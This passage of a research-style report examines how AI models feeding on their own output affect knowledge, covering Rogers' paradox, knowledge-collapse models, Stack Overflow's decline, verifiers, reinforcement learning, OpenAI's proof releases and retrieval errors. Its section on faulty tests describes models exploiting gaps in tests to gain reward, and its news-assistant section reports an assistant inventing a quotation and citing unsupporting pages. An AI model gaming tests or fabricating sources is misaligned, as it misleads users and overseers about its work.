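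Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno object that newly written human text may no longer be independent of models. Keeping text from before chatbots, filtering out machine-written text and paying people to write more all assume that some human behaviour free of models' influence can still be kept or sampled.

The objection is weakest for text from before chatbots, which is independent of them but doesn't cover anything that has happened since. For new text, the objection is stronger the more often people repeat claims from models, which nobody has measured well. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite research showing that words associated with language models have spread into academic writing and podcasts. This shows that models influence how people express themselves, but not necessarily what they believe.

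In Le's equation, *f* falls from 0.3 to 0.15 if half of the facts that seem to come from fresh data actually repeat a model's answers. With *s* = 0.9 and *u* = 0.1, the share of facts the model has right then falls from 69% to 48%. A developer who only checks that people wrote the text would not notice the repetitions.

Where a claim came from therefore matters more than who wrote the sentence. If a nurse has a chatbot write up her notes, the patient's temperature in them still comes from a thermometer.

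Instrument readings, first-hand reports of events and experimental results can still count as fresh data, as long as nobody adjusts them to match a model's answer. Judgments that people record before consulting a model can also count. Researchers might, for example, test pupils after lessons that either match or don't match their preferred learning styles. The scores would be fresh data even if the researchers had learned about learning styles from a chatbot, because the chatbot doesn't determine how the pupils score.

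Asking a chatbot costs much less than running such an experiment, though, so a school may never run it.

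## Who still finds things out when asking a model is cheap

Gathering new evidence takes time or money, while copying an answer takes very little of either. In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers showed that this difference can cancel out the benefit of copying. In his model, behaviour that works today may stop working later. Some people put effort into discovering what works now, and others copy someone from the previous generation, which takes no effort.

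Copiers do well at first, because most of the people they copy found the answer for themselves. As copying spreads, they increasingly copy other copiers, whose answers may be out of date. Copying stops spreading once copiers do no better than people who find answers for themselves. By then the population is no better off than one that never copied, a result known as Rogers' paradox.

### An AI that learns from everyone

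In *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, Katherine Collins, Umang Bhatt and Ilia Sucholutsky added an AI to Rogers' simulation. After each round, the AI becomes as likely to be right as the average person, and anyone can consult it without penalty. People who try to learn for themselves succeed about 63% of the time, after allowing for the penalty for doing so. In the long run, about 58% of the population had the right behaviour, the same as when people could only learn for themselves.

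The researchers then tried two ways of using the AI more carefully. In one, they made it unavailable whenever it was likely to do worse than a person's own search. People relied on it much less, but the long-run result did not change. In the other, they let people see the AI's answer and override it. This raised the long-run level, though the gain was smaller when the world changed rapidly.

A person who can override an AI's answer after doing her own search has two chances to be right. If the AI is right 58% of the time and her search succeeds 63% of the time, at least one of them is right about 84% of the time (1 − 0.42 × 0.37). But she benefits only if she recognizes when the AI is wrong. A teacher who follows an AI's advice to fill a lesson with diagrams may see no reason to override it if her pupils enjoy the lesson.

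Collins and colleagues also simulated people who lose the ability to learn for themselves, at a rate the researchers assumed rather than measured. Each time someone learned from the AI, their chance of learning successfully on their own fell by a tenth, so ten uses would reduce it from 63% to 22%. This lowered the long-run level. But when people could also copy other people, even at a larger penalty than using the AI, they gradually abandoned the AI and the level stayed high.

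### Why accuracy settles at 1 − *c*

Le derives how accurate such a model ends up. A right answer is worth 1 and a wrong answer 0. Finding out always gives the right answer but reduces the payoff by *c*, so it is worth 1 − *c*. Asking the model is free, so it is worth *A*, the model's accuracy.

If *A* is above 1 − *c*, more people ask. Fewer people then write down anything they found out themselves, and the next model is less accurate. If *A* is below 1 − *c*, people go back to finding out and the next model improves. As long as some people do each, accuracy settles where both pay the same:

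*A* = 1 − *c*

With *c* = 0.3, the model ends up 70% accurate and everyone's average payoff is 0.70, the same as without a model. The model is less accurate in fields where the cost of finding out is higher.

To calculate how many people must keep finding out, suppose people write all the training text and the model copies it perfectly. If a share *h* of people find out and a share *u* of facts change between releases, a simplified version of the recursion for lost and outdated facts gives:

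next *A* = (1 − *u*)[*h* + (1 − *h*)*A*]

Setting both accuracies to 1 − *c* gives *h* = *u*(1 − *c*) / [*c*(1 − *u*)]. With *c* = 0.3 and *u* = 0.05, about 12% of people must keep finding things out. That share rises to 18% if the model writes 30% of the training text, or to 29% if only 90% of facts are copied correctly.

As in the drug dose example, a model that always gives the most common answer is slower to accept a change. In Le's simulation, this raised the share of fresh text needed from 12% to 32% but left the final accuracy the same.

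### When checking an answer pays

A third option is to ask the model, check its answer at a cost *k*, and find out for oneself if the answer is wrong. This is worth:

1 − *k* − (1 − *A*)*c*

When accuracy is 1 − *c*, checking is worth 1 − *k* − *c*², while asking and finding out are both worth 1 − *c*. Checking is therefore the best of the three if *k* is below *c*(1 − *c*), which is 0.21 when *c* = 0.3.

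Checkers write correct answers, which improve the next model. As models improve, checking becomes less worthwhile because more of their answers are already right. The population settles where asking and checking have the same average payoff, at *A* = 1 − *k*/(1 − *c*). With *c* = 0.3 and *k* = 0.05, accuracy and average payoff are both 0.93, compared with 0.70 without checking.

The following figures are calculated from Le's equations for *c* = 0.3 and *u* = 0.05, assuming that people write all the text and that copying is perfect.

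| Cost of checking (*k*) | Model's accuracy and average payoff | People who check | People who find out without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.93 | 68% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 0.86 | 32% | 0% |
| 0.15 | 0.79 | 19% | 0% |
| 0.20 | 0.71 | 13% | 0% |
| 0.21 or more | 0.70 | 0% | 12% |

The gain at *k* = 0.05 requires about two-thirds of people to check. Le concludes that tools that make checking easy can keep both people and later models better informed.

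The result also assumes that checks never fail. A teacher who checks a chatbot's advice on learning styles by reading a few articles may find the same mistake in them. Her check would then take little effort but give her no independent evidence about the advice.

### Unequal costs and mistaken trust

Rogers' paradox is less severe when some people can find things out more easily than others. Le considers a case where the effort of finding things out is spread evenly across people between 0 and 0.6, so the average is still 0.3, and the model writes 30% of the text. Accuracy then settles at 0.81 and the average payoff at 0.84, compared with a payoff of 0.70 without the model.

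About a third of people, those with costs below 0.19, still find out for themselves. Someone with a cost of 0.1 gets 0.9 with or without the model, while someone with a cost of 0.5 gets 0.81 instead of 0.5. The model therefore helps the people who find learning hardest, but it depends on the others continuing to learn.

Le has not tested this part of the theory on real users or trained models. It assumes that people move towards whichever option leaves them better off, which they can only do if they have a fair idea of how often the model is right. If everyone overestimated its accuracy by 10 percentage points, people would keep switching to it until it was only 60% accurate. People who asked it would then do worse than if the model had never existed.

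### When private effort also produces public knowledge

People rarely do research just to improve the next model. A programmer fixes a bug because she needs her program to work, and other people benefit if she posts the solution. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models what happens when AI makes that private effort less necessary. This model differs from the one Acemoglu and his co-authors use for beliefs spreading through a network.

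In this model, a good decision requires general knowledge, such as how diseases work, and knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms. A person's effort to learn produces both. She benefits from what she learns about her own case, but her contribution to general knowledge is too small for her to take into account. AI advises her on her own case, so the better its advice, the less reason she has to make the effort.

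General knowledge also becomes outdated as the world changes. If *X* is its precision (the inverse of the variance, so higher is better), *E* is what everyone's effort adds, and *d* is the uncertainty that changes in the world create, then:

next *X* = 1 / [*d* + 1/(*X* + *E*)]

For example, with *d* = 0.25 and *E* = 2, precision stays at 2. If AI halves the effort to *E* = 1, precision gradually falls to 1.56. Effort may then fall further, because knowing about one's own case is less useful when general knowledge is poor.

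Whether this spiral continues until no general knowledge is left depends on the elasticity of effort, the percentage by which effort changes when its marginal return changes by 1%. When little general knowledge is left, halving it reduces the effort needed to maintain it to a quarter of its previous level, and the return on effort to about 71%. At an elasticity of 4, people's effort also falls to a quarter, which is just enough to maintain the remaining knowledge. At an elasticity of 6, it falls to an eighth, and the remaining knowledge disappears.

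When the elasticity is above 4, a society can therefore keep a high level of general knowledge only if it starts with enough; otherwise its knowledge collapses. More accurate AI raises the starting level required, and beyond some level of accuracy, knowledge collapses in every society. When the elasticity is below 4, knowledge settles at a positive level, though more accurate AI still lowers that level.

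An elasticity of 4 is high, since a 10% fall in the return would reduce effort by about a third. Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary of the research, predicts that AI will erode but not eliminate collective knowledge in professions with mandatory training, where effort responds less to the return.

### How much depends on the assumptions

In their appraisal *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (July 2026) stress that collapse requires people to reduce their effort sharply, and that nobody has measured whether they do. Doctors and engineers have licences and reputations to protect, so they may keep learning even when a chatbot answers well. People could also put the time they save into harder problems, which might produce more public knowledge than before.

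Measuring this would be difficult. Kallel and El Louadi propose comparing public contributions as AI tools reach different firms or regions at different times. But they define elasticity as the response to AI accuracy, while the threshold of 4 is for the response to the return on effort, so an estimate of their elasticity could not be compared directly with 4.

A low elasticity would rule out the trap but not every harm. Acemoglu and colleagues prove, under a further technical assumption, that even when the elasticity is below 4, people's long-run payoff rises with AI accuracy only up to a point, then falls towards zero as accuracy increases without limit.

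That extreme result depends on the basic model's assumptions that advice about a particular case is worthless without general knowledge and that AI adds no general knowledge of its own. Kallel and El Louadi dispute the second assumption, citing AlphaFold, whose predictions of protein structures any biologist can use. When Acemoglu and colleagues let AI generate some general knowledge, some remained even in the collapsed state. AI could also help a programmer turn a private fix into public documentation, so that less effort produces more shared knowledge.

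In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that in the model, everyone in a generation is identical and generations do not overlap, so there are no older experts who keep teaching after younger people have stopped finding things out.

The proposed remedies also differ in how practical they are. The Stone Center summary describes a temporary moratorium on AI that gives personalized advice, followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. Kallel and El Louadi reply that no developer has an incentive to make its product worse. They prefer better ways to share validated human knowledge, which also always raises welfare in the original model.

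### Programmers have stopped posting questions

Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer each other's questions, provides the clearest evidence that people contribute less. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives these counts from the site's database:

| Period | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,183,926 |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
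| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January–July 2026 | 12,322 |

In July 2026 people posted 1,442 questions, compared with 207,204 in the busiest month, March 2014. The counts leave out deleted questions, so the true decline is probably steeper.

ChatGPT cannot have started this decline, because it came out in November 2022. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* (2025) dates a faster fall to June 2020. Techzine reports that many users blame hostile moderation, and that Stack Overflow does not consider the number of questions a good measure. But yearly questions fell by 39% in the six years to 2022 and by 92% in the next three, so older problems alone are unlikely to explain the acceleration.

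Comparisons with other websites suggest that AI contributed to the fall in posts on Stack Overflow. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) estimated that ChatGPT's release reduced weekly posts there by 16%, with larger falls for the most widely used programming languages. Kallel and El Louadi cite a later estimate of about 25% within six months, relative to similar platforms and regions with restricted access to ChatGPT. *Beyond Code* (2025) describes research that found a fall on Stack Overflow but no effect on Reddit, a general discussion site.

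### Whether the remaining questions are newer or harder

Losing basic questions might matter little if people still posted the difficult ones. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites studies in which the remaining questions were longer, more complex and better documented. Posting fell mostly among newer users, while experienced contributors remained active. However, posts made soon after ChatGPT's release received similar votes to earlier ones, which suggests the site was losing more than poor or duplicate questions.

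People also still ask about new technology. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026) counted 6,503 topic labels that first appeared on Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release. New labels also appeared before ChatGPT, so this count alone does not show that questions have become more novel.

*What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) reports a different pattern on a smaller site for programmers who use Ethereum, a blockchain platform. Questions fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025. They included more detail, such as error messages, but did not shift towards the topics that had been hardest to get answers on. The most experienced users wrote 53.5% of the accepted answers in 2020 and 10.9% in 2022, too early for chatbots to have caused the drop.

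Stack Overflow probably gets fewer hard questions now, even if its average question has become harder. It received about 8% as many questions in 2025 as in 2022. If more than 8% of the 2022 questions were hard, the number of hard questions fell even if every 2025 question was hard.

### Wikipedia and private conversations

The evidence from Wikipedia is less dramatic. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lyu and others, which found that people read and wrote articles less in areas where ChatGPT is a good substitute. PPC Land reports that human traffic to Wikipedia fell by 8% over a year, while automated programs that collect pages pushed total visits up. Fewer readers may eventually mean fewer editors, but a fall in traffic does not show that people are writing less.

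These figures don't measure how much people find out, because someone can solve a problem without publishing the solution. Kallel and El Louadi point out that the same reasoning may have moved to private chats and companies' internal websites. Knowledge that stays there is still lost to the public.

A model's developer may lose less information than its users do. When a programmer runs a chatbot's code and tells the chatbot that it failed, the error message is independent evidence about that answer. If the developer trains on such conversations, the next model can learn from her test even though other programmers never see it.

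## Checking models by proof, test and experiment

A programmer who runs code written by a chatbot is using a verifier, a procedure that accepts or rejects an answer by testing it. Developers use verifiers on a much larger scale to train models. A model generates many answers, the verifier accepts some of them, and the developer trains the next model on those. The old model wrote every accepted answer, but the verifier's selection adds information from outside that model.

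Suppose 30% of a model's answers are right, and the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it accepts 270 of the 300 right ones and 70 of the 700 wrong ones, so about 79% of the accepted answers are right. If the next model's answers are right at that same 79% rate and the developer filters them in the same way, about 97% of the accepted answers will be right.

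This works because the verifier's mistakes are random. But suppose 400 of the 700 wrong answers express one misconception, which the verifier shares, so it accepts 90% of those answers too. It then accepts 270 right answers, 360 with the misconception and 30 with other mistakes.

| Rounds of filtering | Right, if the verifier's mistakes are random | Right, if it shares the misconception | Misconception, if it shares it |
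|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| 1 | 79% | 41% | 55% |
| 2 | 97% | 43% | 57% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 43% | 57% |

The second verifier removes the scattered mistakes, but the misconception remains more common than the truth, by four to three, however often the developer repeats the filtering. A teacher who believes in learning styles would have this effect if she graded a chatbot's lesson plans.

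### How reliable a verifier has to be

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, prove that there is a threshold for questions with two possible answers. They assume unlimited model-written data and a verifier that judges each example independently. If the verifier accepts a share φ of right answers and a share ψ of wrong ones, the threshold is:

*p*\* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

If the first model's error rate is below *p*\*, most accepted answers are right, and the next model becomes as accurate as the best possible one. Above *p*\*, most accepted answers are wrong, and the next model learns the opposite of the truth. The threshold is 50% without a verifier and 90% with the verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones.

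The threshold depends only on the ratio of ψ to φ. A strict verifier that discards half of the right answers but accepts only 1% of the wrong ones has a threshold of 98%. It wastes computing time but doesn't make the next model much less accurate.

Feng and colleagues tested the idea on a small model that calculated eigenvalues, numbers that describe a matrix and are easy for a computer to check. The model's first answer was within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of matrices. When it produced 50 candidates for each matrix, at least one was that accurate for 60.4% of matrices, but the candidate it rated most probable was that accurate for only 19.2%. The model therefore often produced an accurate answer without ranking it first.

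New models trained on 10 million unfiltered answers did worse than the original model, which had learned from 200,000 correct examples. When a perfect verifier filtered the answers, accuracy nearly doubled. The new models roughly matched the original when the verifier accepted every right answer and about half of the wrong ones. For a model that is wrong 80% of the time, the theorem would require a stricter verifier, one that accepts no more than a quarter of the wrong answers. A weaker verifier may have been enough here because eigenvalues can be wrong in countless ways, while a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer.

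More data does not always make up for a weak verifier. In simulations with one such verifier, training on about 10,000 accepted examples gave better results than training on more.

A model that answers well can also be a poor verifier. In another experiment, Llama 2 wrote news summaries, and the researchers trained new models on a selection of them. Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2, but training on its selection worked about as well as training on a random one. Training on Llama 2's own selection produced a model better than the original. Selecting the summaries whose words overlapped most with professionally written ones worked best, but the researchers also graded the new models' summaries by this overlap, so the result may exaggerate how much the summaries improved for a reader.

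### How a model approaches its verifier's beliefs

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, study a formal model of linear regression over many rounds, in which a verifier accepts data points close enough to its belief. Apart from random error, each round multiplies the distance between the model's estimate and the verifier's belief by a factor ρ less than 1. If the amount of accepted data keeps growing, the estimate eventually reaches the verifier's belief, whether or not that belief is true.

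In a simplified example, the true value is 10, the verifier's estimate is 11, and ρ is 0.5. A model that starts at 8 moves to 9.5, 10.25, 10.63 and 10.81. Its error falls from 2 to 0.25 in two rounds, then rises towards 1. A model that starts at 10.5 gets worse from the first round. A stricter verifier makes the model approach 11 faster, but does not change where it ends up.

Yi and colleagues also trained an image generator on 500 pictures of handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on its own output. They kept the 10% of generated pictures that a verifier, trained to tell real pictures from generated ones, rated most realistic. With a verifier trained on 60,000 real pictures, the generator ended with a score of 21.2 (lower is better), compared with 17.6 for a generator trained directly on all 60,000. Verifiers trained on fewer real pictures stopped helping earlier or made the results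 worse. Without a verifier, the pictures deteriorated severely.

The amount of accepted data also matters in practice. *Spend Wisely* (2025) reports experiments in which models trained on filtered answers in repeated rounds. Performance first improved and then declined when every round used the same amount of data. Increasing the amount each round usually prevented the decline.

Le summarizes the result of Yi and colleagues as saying that verifiers can raise a model only to their own level. "Level" here means how accurately a verifier judges answers, not how well it produces them. A model trained with a proof-checking program can learn to find new proofs, even if the program cannot find any interesting ones itself.

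### Rewards for right answers

Filtering trains a model only on accepted answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) also uses the rejected ones. In the version that *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes, the model reasons about a question and gives a final answer. The reward is 1 if the answer matches the ground truth and 0 if it doesn't. For code, the reward can depend on whether the program passes a set of tests.

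Common training methods compare several attempts at the same question. If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25. In simplified form, training makes each right attempt more likely, with a strength of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and each wrong attempt less likely, with a strength of 0.25. If all eight are wrong, no attempt is better than the average, so the model learns nothing from the question. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average will get all eight wrong more than 99% of the time.

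Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) cites a study in which RLVR often made models more likely to solve a problem on a single attempt. But it did not widen the range of problems they could solve at least once in many attempts, and sometimes narrowed it.

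A made-up case shows how both can happen. A model solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 1%. After training, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B. Its average success on a single attempt rises from 10.5% to 45%. But given 200 attempts at each problem, the model before training would almost certainly solve A and have an 87% chance of solving B, while the trained model would solve only A.

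*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that models learn to combine simple steps into reasoning they did not produce before. It cites experiments on invented tasks in which success over many attempts also rose substantially. If a model gets each of ten steps right half the time, it completes all ten in about 0.1% of attempts. Raising its success on each step to 90% through training increases that to about 35%. No single step is new, but the complete solution was so rare before training that it hardly matters whether we call it a new ability.

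*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026) treats the question as unresolved. It cites evidence that models can already backtrack and check their work before reinforcement learning, and that the training mainly teaches them when to do so. In another study it cites, starting the model Qwen3's answers with a short cue such as "Alright" produced much of the same improvement without any training.

Under either explanation, a more reliable answer is a correction for someone who asks a chatbot a question once. Which explanation is right matters more in later rounds, because a verifier can't accept a rare solution that the model no longer proposes.

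RLVR also does not correct errors in the reasoning if the final answer is right. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tested whether a second model could work out the answer from the reasoning alone, and concluded that rewarding right answers does not ensure that it can. A student who reads flawed reasoning could learn a mistake from it along with the right answer.

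### Hundreds of proofs, fewer than half of them formalized

Mathematics has some of the strictest verifiers. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, people or models write a statement and its proof as code, and a program checks that every step follows from earlier ones. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI released ten mathematical results by one of its models. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) reports that each came with a formal proof that a computer could recheck. OpenAI took responsibility for the proofs' correctness in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

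OpenAI's next large release was less thoroughly checked. On 6 October the company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, about 42% of the main results had a Lean formalization. OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors.

A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* attributes this to a sign error. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing some proofs and correcting some claims. A proof checker catches errors of this kind if the code it checks follows the manuscript.

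These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the release, but that figure cannot be taken as its error rate, since nobody could have examined all 722 in a day. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the sign error, whereas Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says that OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit.

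OpenAI's confidence in a proof had been an unreliable sign of its correctness before. In February 2026 the company published attempts at ten research problems from a challenge called First Proof. Its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says it is hard to establish whether such proofs are correct without expert review. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, the company thought after such a review that at least five were probably correct, but experts had rejected one it had been confident in.

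The October manuscripts can enter the belief loop before anyone has checked them. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI records corrections as new versions and keeps the earlier ones public, which lets mathematicians see what changed. But a program that collects training text could pick up a faulty version without its correction. A later model could then repeat the error or build on it, as the two dependent manuscripts did.

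### When a test checks the wrong thing

A proof checker verifies only the code it is given. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion, with a written proof and a version in code for the proof checker Lean. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compares the two and finds that the Lean code often assumes stronger limits on how quickly certain functions can change than the corresponding written results do. The Lean version therefore does not guarantee that the written proof is correct.

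The mismatch probably doesn't invalidate the result. Anders Hansen, the Cambridge mathematician who led the comparison, thinks the code contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. People who learn the argument from the paper could still pick up a mistake, because the checker tested only the proof in the code.

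Proof checkers do not test whether a result is new either. Scientific American reports that the key step in one of OpenAI's celebrated results combined ideas from papers from 2016 and 2019, which the company did not seem to acknowledge in its first announcement.

Software tests can be wrong in more ordinary ways. A test for a program that sorts customers by surname might require two people called Smith to appear in a particular order, even though the instructions didn't specify one. It would then reject correct programs that put them the other way round. Another test might use only short lists and accept a program that fails on long ones.

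A test that rejects good programs mostly wastes them, although a model can also learn an arbitrary habit from it. Accepting bad programs can do much more harm when correct solutions are rare. If a model solves a hard task correctly in one of 1,000 attempts but exploits a gap in the test in one of 50, about 95% of the rewarded attempts exploit the gap. Training then raises the model's test score while making it worse at the task, so the decline doesn't show in the score.

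A developer can look for faults in a test by having people examine a sample of both accepted and rejected answers. Checking only the rejected answers would miss every program that passed because of a gap in the test.

### What a laboratory can settle

Proof and experiment can answer different questions about the same theory. In October 2026 OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of modern physics, is mathematically sound. According to Hindustan Times, many physicists regard that question as unimportant because the theory's predictions already match measurements. A proof that a drug works in patients, however, would depend on assumptions about the human body that someone has to test.

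Experiments can supply strong independent evidence, but they are noisier than proof checkers. Suppose a model proposes 100 compounds as treatments, and 5 of them work. An experiment passes 80% of the compounds that work and 5% of those that don't. On average, 4 effective compounds and 4.75 ineffective ones pass, so only about 46% of the compounds that pass work.

If a second laboratory tests the compounds that passed, an average of 3.2 effective and 0.24 ineffective ones pass again, so about 93% of the compounds that pass both tests are effective. The improvement is smaller if both laboratories can make the same error, for example by using the same contaminated sample.

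The same calculation shows why proposals from a better model need less checking. If 30 of the 100 compounds worked instead of five, 87% of those that passed the first experiment would work.

### Speed, cost and missing failures

A developer can run many rounds of training in the time an experiment takes. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to find its Navier–Stokes solution, and that formalizing and verifying it took another 17 hours. A trial of a teaching method, by contrast, may take a school year.

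Outside evidence can remove less error from the loop when tests are slow. If a laboratory can test 50 of the 5,000 doubtful claims that a model makes between releases, and each result bears on only one claim, the share of error removed (*v* in the first section's formula) is at most 1%. Researchers can remove more by testing claims that many others depend on. In the October release, for instance, one correction affected three manuscripts.

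Human review is also slow. If a specialist needed a week for each manuscript, checking the remaining 719 would take almost 14 years of work. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory. Infobae reports that he found seven of them relevant and that one of those seven had a Lean verification. When proposals take little effort to produce, the work can therefore shift from finding an answer to deciding which answers deserve attention.

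OpenAI, by contrast, has kept its 1,147-page Yang–Mills proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. This keeps any error out of the public record, but it also prevents other mathematicians from finding the error.

Publishing only successes creates a further problem. The October manuscripts came from an evaluation of about 4,000 problems, and Sutherland thinks OpenAI should also publish the thousands that its model failed to solve. Without them, mathematicians can't tell which fields its answers are usually good in. A later model trained on the collection would also learn from many confident solutions and hardly any examples of the model giving up.

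The effect on experimental science could be worse. If the laboratory in the earlier example published only its successes, each after a single experiment, more than half of the treatments it reported would not work. It would leave out about 91 compounds that had failed the test. Other laboratories' models could then propose the same compounds, and nobody reading the literature would know that someone had already tried them.

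## Looking answers up in outside sources

A chatbot can look up answers that no proof checker could verify, such as who is Pope. With retrieval, a correction can reach users soon after someone publishes it, without retraining the model. A model whose training data end in 2024 can find a page reporting that Pope Francis died in April 2025 and that Leo XIV succeeded him. It can also look up facts that its training text mentioned too rarely for it to remember correctly.

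A retrieved page helps only if it contains evidence that the model did not supply. In the first section's formula, such a page raises *v*, the share of error that outside evidence removes. A page copied from a chatbot leaves *v* unchanged, and it may raise *w*, people's reliance on the model, if they trust an answer more because it has a link.

### From question to citation

A system that answers from documents goes through roughly six steps.

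| Step | What the system does | Error it can remove | Error it can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | Turns the user's message into search terms | Drops a false assumption in the message | Searches for pages that share the assumption |
| Search | Collects possibly relevant pages | Finds facts too new or rare for the model to know | Misses the page with the right answer |
| Ranking | Orders the pages and keeps the top few | Puts first-hand, recent reports first | Prefers fluent copies to the original |
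| Reading | Puts text from those pages into the model's context | Supplies a fact the model misremembered | Takes satire for news or an old report for a current one |
| Answer | Writes a reply from the pages and the model's memory | Points out that the pages disagree | Repeats the remembered mistake anyway |
| Citation | Attaches links to claims | Lets a reader check | Links to a page that does not support the claim |

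The wording of a query can by itself determine what a search returns. A teacher who asks for activities for visual learners will mostly get those, while one who asks whether matching lessons to learning styles works is more likely to get research. Even then, only one of Newton and colleagues' 112 papers tested whether matching works, so a search that returned ten of them at random would include it about 9% of the time.

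An AI model may find the right page and still give an outdated answer. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists at 22 public broadcasters tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. When they asked who the Pope was, three of the four assistants named Francis, who had already died, in at least one answer. Copilot also gave the date of his death, so it had probably retrieved the news and still answered from its training data.

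Retrieval can also introduce errors. Copilot reported that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's website about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not.

### How often answers and citations are wrong

The journalists rated 2,709 answers to 30 questions about the news. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem (31%), followed by accuracy (20%). Some answers had no source, some linked to pages that did not contain the claim, and a few linked to pages that did not exist.

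Each of the four assistants had significant accuracy issues in 18–22% of its answers. Their sourcing differed much more, with significant issues in 72% of Gemini's answers, 24% of ChatGPT's and 15% of both Copilot's and Perplexity's. Gemini was therefore not much less accurate than the others, but its poor citations made its mistakes harder to catch. It linked to no specific page in 42% of its answers.

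The instructions may have contributed to this, because each broadcaster asked the assistants to use its material where possible. Gemini often credited the broadcaster without linking to anything the broadcaster had published. The results also varied by question. Excluding sourcing issues, 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

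The BBC had run a similar test about six months earlier. Between the two rounds, the share of the answers the BBC checked that had a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with a significant accuracy issue fell from 31% to 25%. The questions and product versions were not identical, so the comparison is rough. All the versions are now old, and current assistants may do better. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reports that the broadcasters are looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

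### When a mistake becomes its own source

A citation can appear to support a claim without providing any evidence for it. In the EBU study, Perplexity quoted a Birmingham City Council spokesperson on a strike by refuse collectors. The BBC's journalists could not find the quotation in the cited article or anywhere else, and it appeared to be made up.

Suppose a blogger had copied that quotation into a post about the strike. Another assistant, asked what the council had said, could repeat the quotation and cite the post as its source. The citation would pass a check because the post does contain those words. If a second blogger then copied the new answer, a third assistant could cite both posts. Perplexity itself might later find the posts and cite them as confirmation of the quotation it had invented.

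Suppose a reader of two such pages starts at 50% confidence that the quotation is genuine, and that a writer who checks with the council is four times as likely to publish it if it is genuine as if it isn't. If both writers check separately, the odds that it is genuine rise by a factor of 4 × 4 = 16, and the reader's confidence rises to 94%. If only the first writer checks and the second copies the first, the odds rise by a factor of 4, and her confidence rises to 80% and stays there however many more copies she finds.

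If neither writer checked and both pages trace back to a claim the assistant made up, the reader's confidence should stay at 50%. A copy adds evidence only to the extent that whoever made it would have noticed a mistake.

### Whether search systems prefer model-written pages

Such circles become more likely if search systems rank model-written pages above human ones. Many search systems use dense retrievers, which turn queries and passages into lists of numbers and return the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's. In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, Xion and Nejdl (2026) mixed human-written passages with Llama 2's rewrites of them.

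On a set of scientific queries, the retriever Contriever ranked the right human passage first 27.7% of the time and a model's rewrite of it first 22.7% of the time. After further training on MS MARCO, a widely used collection of search queries and passages, it ranked the human passage first 24.0% of the time and the rewrite first 31.0% of the time. Other retrievers also ranked model-written text higher after this training, but without it, which they ranked higher varied by dataset.

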